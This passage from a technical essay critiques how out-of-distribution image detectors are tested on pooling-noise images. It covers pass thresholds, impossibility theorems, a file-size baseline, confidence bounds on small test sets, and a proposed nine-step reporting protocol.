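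A detector's failure does not refute narrower claims about it. If its developers claimed only that it separates ImageNet photographs from photographs of plants outside ImageNet's classes, that claim may still hold even if the detector accepts black squares as in-distribution.

How much a pass shows also depends on the pass mark. If ID and OOD scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 60% corresponds to an FPR of about 90% at 95% TPR, so a detector could pass at that AUROC while accepting about nine in ten OOD images. Bitterwolf and colleagues set their limit at an FPR of 10%, which requires an AUROC of about 98% under the same assumption.

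### When a failure does not matter

A developer might reply that no user will ever send a patchwork of coloured squares. This is a good reply if the source of the images can't produce such patchworks, or if an earlier check removes them. The number of mistakes in use is the number of patchworks that arrive multiplied by the share the detector accepts, so even a detector that accepts all of them makes no mistakes of this kind if none arrive.

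The reply is much weaker for flat images, because cameras can produce them when they fail or when something covers the lens. If the lens of a camera that records 30 frames per second is covered for a minute, the camera produces 1,800 nearly identical frames, and a detector that accepts one of them will probably accept them all. The reply is also weak for a service that lets anyone upload a file, since an attacker can look for images that the detector accepts.

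Even if the test images never occur in practice, a detector that fails on them may fail on real images for the same reason. The latent typicality test misses both Noise-4 and SVHN's photographs of house numbers because their latent vectors have ordinary length. Before dismissing a failure as artificial, it is worth finding out which property of the images causes it and whether any realistic input shares that property.

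### No detector beats chance on everything

Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on every detector that judges one image at a time. Let P be the ID distribution and φ(x) the score of an image x. The score may even use perfect knowledge of P. Provided that different ID images can share a score, there is a distribution Q, different from P, such that

$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}\bigl(\phi(x)<k\bigr)=\Pr_{x\sim P}\bigl(\phi(x)<k\bigr)\quad\text{for every threshold } k$$

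The detector then flags the same share of images from Q as from P at every threshold, so its AUROC is 50%.

The proof changes the probabilities of individual images but keeps the frequency of each score the same. Suppose P produces four images, each with probability 25%. Images A and B have a score of 1, and images C and D have a score of 2. Let Q produce A and C with probability 12.5% each, and B and D with probability 37.5% each. The distributions differ, but under both, half the images score 1 and half score 2. In the general proof, Q takes some probability away from a subset of the images at each score and gives it to the others with that score.

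Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional Gaussian centred on the origin, using the true log density as the score. They draw points (x₁, x₂) and flip the sign of x₂ whenever the two coordinates have opposite signs. Every point keeps its distance from the origin, and therefore its log density, even though two of the four quadrants are now empty. A test that flags log densities unusually far from the average in either direction also fails, because it uses the same log densities.

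This is less alarming than it sounds, because the Q in the proof contains only images that P can also produce, in different proportions. Few people would expect a detector to flag a photograph as foreign because such photographs have become more common. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the two distributions don't overlap, the true density of P separates them perfectly, since it is zero for every foreign image.

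Nobody has the true density, so a detector has to learn from a finite sample. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that no learning algorithm can guarantee a low error for every pair of non-overlapping distributions, even with no preset limit on the number of ID samples it can draw. Any finite sample is compatible with infinitely many such pairs, which differ in which images between and around the samples are ID.

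Learning becomes possible if every OOD image is more than some known distance τ from every ID image. The detector can then accept everything within τ of a training image and reject the rest. It never accepts an OOD image, and it rejects fewer ID images as the training data grows. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) similarly proves several impossibility theorems, then finds that some of their conditions may not hold in practice.

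Coarse pooling noise shows how hard it can be to meet the distance condition with raw pixels. Suppose photographs average to mid-grey and each differs from it by 60 grey levels (root mean square, an invented figure). A flat grey image is then 60 levels from each photograph, while two unrelated photographs are typically 60 × √2, or about 85, levels apart. A value of τ large enough to accept most new photographs might therefore also accept Noise-32. Distances between a classifier's features may work better, depending on the classifier.

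Passing every test set in a collection does not guarantee that a detector will pass the next one. More test sets help only if there is some reason to think that the images a system will encounter resemble those in the collection.

### A detector that only measures file size

A pass can mean very little, because even a very simple detector that can't tell horses, lorries and faces apart can achieve one. Such a detector could losslessly compress each new image and accept it if the file size falls within the middle 95% of file sizes for the training photographs, compressed the same way.

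To calculate the response to pooling noise, we assume the compressor is PNG with one extra rule. If an image consists entirely of single-colour squares on a regular grid, the compressor stores one byte per colour channel for each square. It also records the pooling size, but the table omits those few bits. The last column repeats the entropy of each set, and no lossless compressor can average fewer bits than this.

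| Set | Bytes per image | Bits per dimension | Entropy, bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-1 | 3,072 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Noise-2 | 768 | 2.00 | 1.81 |
| Noise-4 | 192 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Noise-8 | 48 | 0.13 | 0.082 |
| Noise-16 | 12 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Noise-32 | 3 | 0.0078 | 0.0032 |

Photographs take far more space to encode than the coarser sets. Even Glow, which was trained on CIFAR-10, uses 3.35 bits per dimension for an average photograph, or about 1,290 bytes. A general-purpose compressor will usually use more.

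The detector rejects raw noise because, as Serrà and colleagues found, noise images produce larger PNG files than practically all CIFAR-10 photographs. It also rejects Noise-8, Noise-16 and Noise-32, unless a noticeable share of photographs fit into 48 bytes.

Noise-4 takes 192 bytes, and photographs that compress to so few bytes must be rare. FashionMNIST's pictures of clothing had smaller PNG files than CIFAR-10 photographs in 99.7% of pairs, yet Zhang and colleagues' PixelCNN++, trained on such clothing pictures, still needs roughly 280 bytes for an average one. Only Noise-2 is close to the threshold. The detector rejects it if fewer than 2.5% of the training photographs compress to under 768 bytes, which seems likely.

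So a detector that uses no information about image content rejects at least five of the six sets, and probably all six. It would be nearly useless on many photographs. Serrà and colleagues used PNG size as the score and got AUROCs of 48.3% for CIFAR-100 and 54.8% for TinyImageNet, both close to chance.

The choice of compressor could change the result at Noise-4. The iResNet mixture fails there, which suggests that the JPEG2000 sizes of Noise-4 images fall within the range for photographs, so a detector based on JPEG2000 size would probably accept them. JPEG2000 evidently uses many more than 192 bytes to encode each of these images.

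This affects how much of a pass can be attributed to the density model. Osada and colleagues say that their results on 224×224 images, all for pooling noise, validate their claims for large images. But the mixture is given the compressed size directly, so file size alone might have done as well on most of the nine sets. A compression-only baseline would show how much the flow contributes.

### What 400 images can show

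If a detector accepts a share p of the images from some generator, the chance that it accepts none of n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The bound is 0.75% for the 400 images in each of Bitterwolf and colleagues' unit tests, so the detector might still accept up to 7,500 of a million images from the same generator. The bound is 0.29% for the 1,024 images that Osada and colleagues used, and lowering it to 0.1% requires about 3,000 images.

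When a detector has clean results at six pooling sizes, each of the six bounds has its own chance of being wrong. Dividing the allowed 5% chance of error by six gives 95% confidence that all six bounds hold at once, and raises the bound for 400 images from 0.75% to 1.2%.

Results near the pass mark are less certain. A detector that accepts 40 of 400 images just passes, but its true acceptance rate could be as high as 13%. A detector with a true rate of 12% would pass about one time in eight. So if one detector fails one more test than another, the difference may be due to chance if one of them was close to the limit.

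These calculations assume that the images are independent draws that differ from each other. In the black and white tests, the 400 images are practically one image repeated, which is why the rates cluster at 0% and 100%. Testing 4,000 of them would reveal little more than testing one. The grey images vary more, but if colours are stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255, there are only 256 possible shades, and 400 random draws contain about 200 of them.

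The Noise-32 images are independent draws, so the 0.75% bound is valid, but it applies only to near-greys, not to flat colours in general.

When the images in a set have almost the same score, the FPR depends more on the threshold than on the number of images. The threshold comes from a sample of ID photographs. With 1,024 photographs, the true share of ID images accepted has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points around the intended 95%. If the scores of a Noise-32 set lie close to the threshold, using a different sample of photographs could change the FPR from 0% to 100%.

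More test images also can't make up for having only one trained model, because a claim about a method covers every model someone might train with it. If three retrained models all pass, the same formula with n = 3 gives a bound of 63%, so more than half of training runs could still produce a model that fails.

### Training and tuning on noise

A noise test becomes weaker if the detector has already learned from the same kind of noise. The effect of such training can be strong. When Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ on FashionMNIST in the ordinary way, its AUROC for MNIST digits as OOD images was 9.7%. When they also trained it to give the digits low likelihoods, the AUROC rose to 100%, while the average log-likelihood of held-out clothing images barely changed, from −1,550 to −1,562. Both results are averages over five training runs.

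The 100% doesn't show that the model got better at recognising OOD images in general, and Zhang and colleagues report no results for it on other OOD sets. Training a model to reject pooling noise and then testing it on pooling noise would have the same problem.

Holding some pooling sizes out of training doesn't make them a fair test. In every set from Noise-2 to Noise-32, each square consists of exactly equal pixels, and a model can learn to detect that from one or two examples. If training used Noise-2 and Noise-16, a perfect result on Noise-8 might show only that the model detects identical neighboring pixels. Noise smoothed with a Gaussian filter would be a fairer test because it has coarse structure without uniform squares.

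Choosing a detector's settings by their results on noise has a milder version of the same effect. If a researcher tries ten settings, and each independently has a 30% chance of passing the noise test for reasons unrelated to its general quality, the chance that at least one passes is 97%. ODIN's near-zero error rates on noise need the same caution because it was tuned on the same kind of noise.

Osada and colleagues also used some of their test data to choose between models. They had theoretical reasons for preferring Glow, iResNet and ResFlow to two other flows, but they also relied on plots of how well each flow separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN and CelebA, two of their later test sets.

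### What an average hides

These are the averages of the AUROCs for four detectors over the six pooling sizes, along with the lowest single result:

| Detector | Average AUROC | Lowest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| WAIC | 96.1% | 88.3% (Noise-4) |
| Ratio to general model | 94.3% | 73.5% (Noise-2) |
| Mixture, iResNet | 85.0% | 10.8% (Noise-4) |
| Latent typicality | 80.4% | 36.9% (Noise-4) |

The iResNet mixture is almost perfect at five sizes and nearly always wrong at the sixth, but a reader who saw only the averages might think it was a fairly good detector that made some errors at every size. Merging the six sets into one test set hides the failure just as much, because the merged AUROC is exactly the average of the six if the sets are equally large.

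Since that failure is confined to one of the six sizes, there may be other failures at sizes nobody tested. The published sizes for 32×32 images are all powers of two, and they also match the internal structure of some models. The Glow model that Serrà and colleagues used rearranges pixels in groups of 2×2, so each group in a Noise-2 image contains four identical pixels. Many vision transformers divide an image into 16×16 patches, and each patch of a Noise-16 image is a single colour.

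Cutting each 32×32 image from a random position in a larger patchwork would deal with both problems. It would allow any pooling size, including 3, 5 and 6, and stop the squares from always lining up with the model's grid.

### A protocol for pooling-noise tests

The following steps would make a result easier to reproduce and harder to misread.

1. **State the claim and the pass mark in advance.** "Accepts at most 10% of the images at every pooling size when it accepts 95% of ID photographs" is a claim that a test can refute. Also state whether any kind of noise played a part in training or tuning.

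2. **Report every pooling size separately.** For each κ, give the AUROC, the number of images accepted and the number tested. If there has to be a single summary figure, use the number of sizes failed or the worst result.

3. **Describe how the images were made.** Name the enlargement method, preferably nearest-neighbour, and say whether the program rounded the averages to whole grey levels. If κ doesn't divide the image width, explain what happened to the remainder.

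4. **Describe the preprocessing.** Generate the noise at the size the model expects. If the model's own pipeline enlarges a 32×32 image to 224×224 with bilinear interpolation, the sharp edges become gradients and κ no longer describes what the model receives. Cropping and colour normalisation belong in the description too.

5. **State and check the direction of the score.** Raw noise provides a simple check for plain likelihood, because any reasonable model of photographs has to rank it below them. An AUROC near 0% for Noise-1 therefore means that the sign is wrong. Osada and colleagues' PixelCNN++ results, which appear to be reversed, start at Noise-2 and so lack the set that would have settled the matter.

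6. **Add a version with the contrast restored.** To undo the loss of contrast from averaging, multiply each average's distance from mid-grey (127.5) by κ and clip the few values that fall outside the range from 0 to 255. For the coarser sets, that is about 8% of them. Do this before rounding, because a rounded Noise-32 image would have only ten possible levels per channel after stretching and clipping. If a detector fails the ordinary version but passes this one, low contrast is probably part of the cause.

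7. **Include a compression-only baseline.** Use the middle 95% of training file sizes as the accepted range, and name the compressor. If the baseline rejects the same sets as the detector, the test gives no evidence that the detector has learned anything beyond complexity.

8. **Test more than one trained model.** If retraining is too expensive, limit the conclusion to the model that was tested.

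9. **Pair the noise with checked photographs.** For ImageNet-1K classifiers, NINCO is one option. Bitterwolf and colleagues also provide 2,715 images that remained after they removed known objects from samples of 11 older test sets. CIFAR-10 needs the same care. Serrà and colleagues warn that CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet share some kinds of animals and vehicles with it, so a classifier that accepts one of those pictures may be right.
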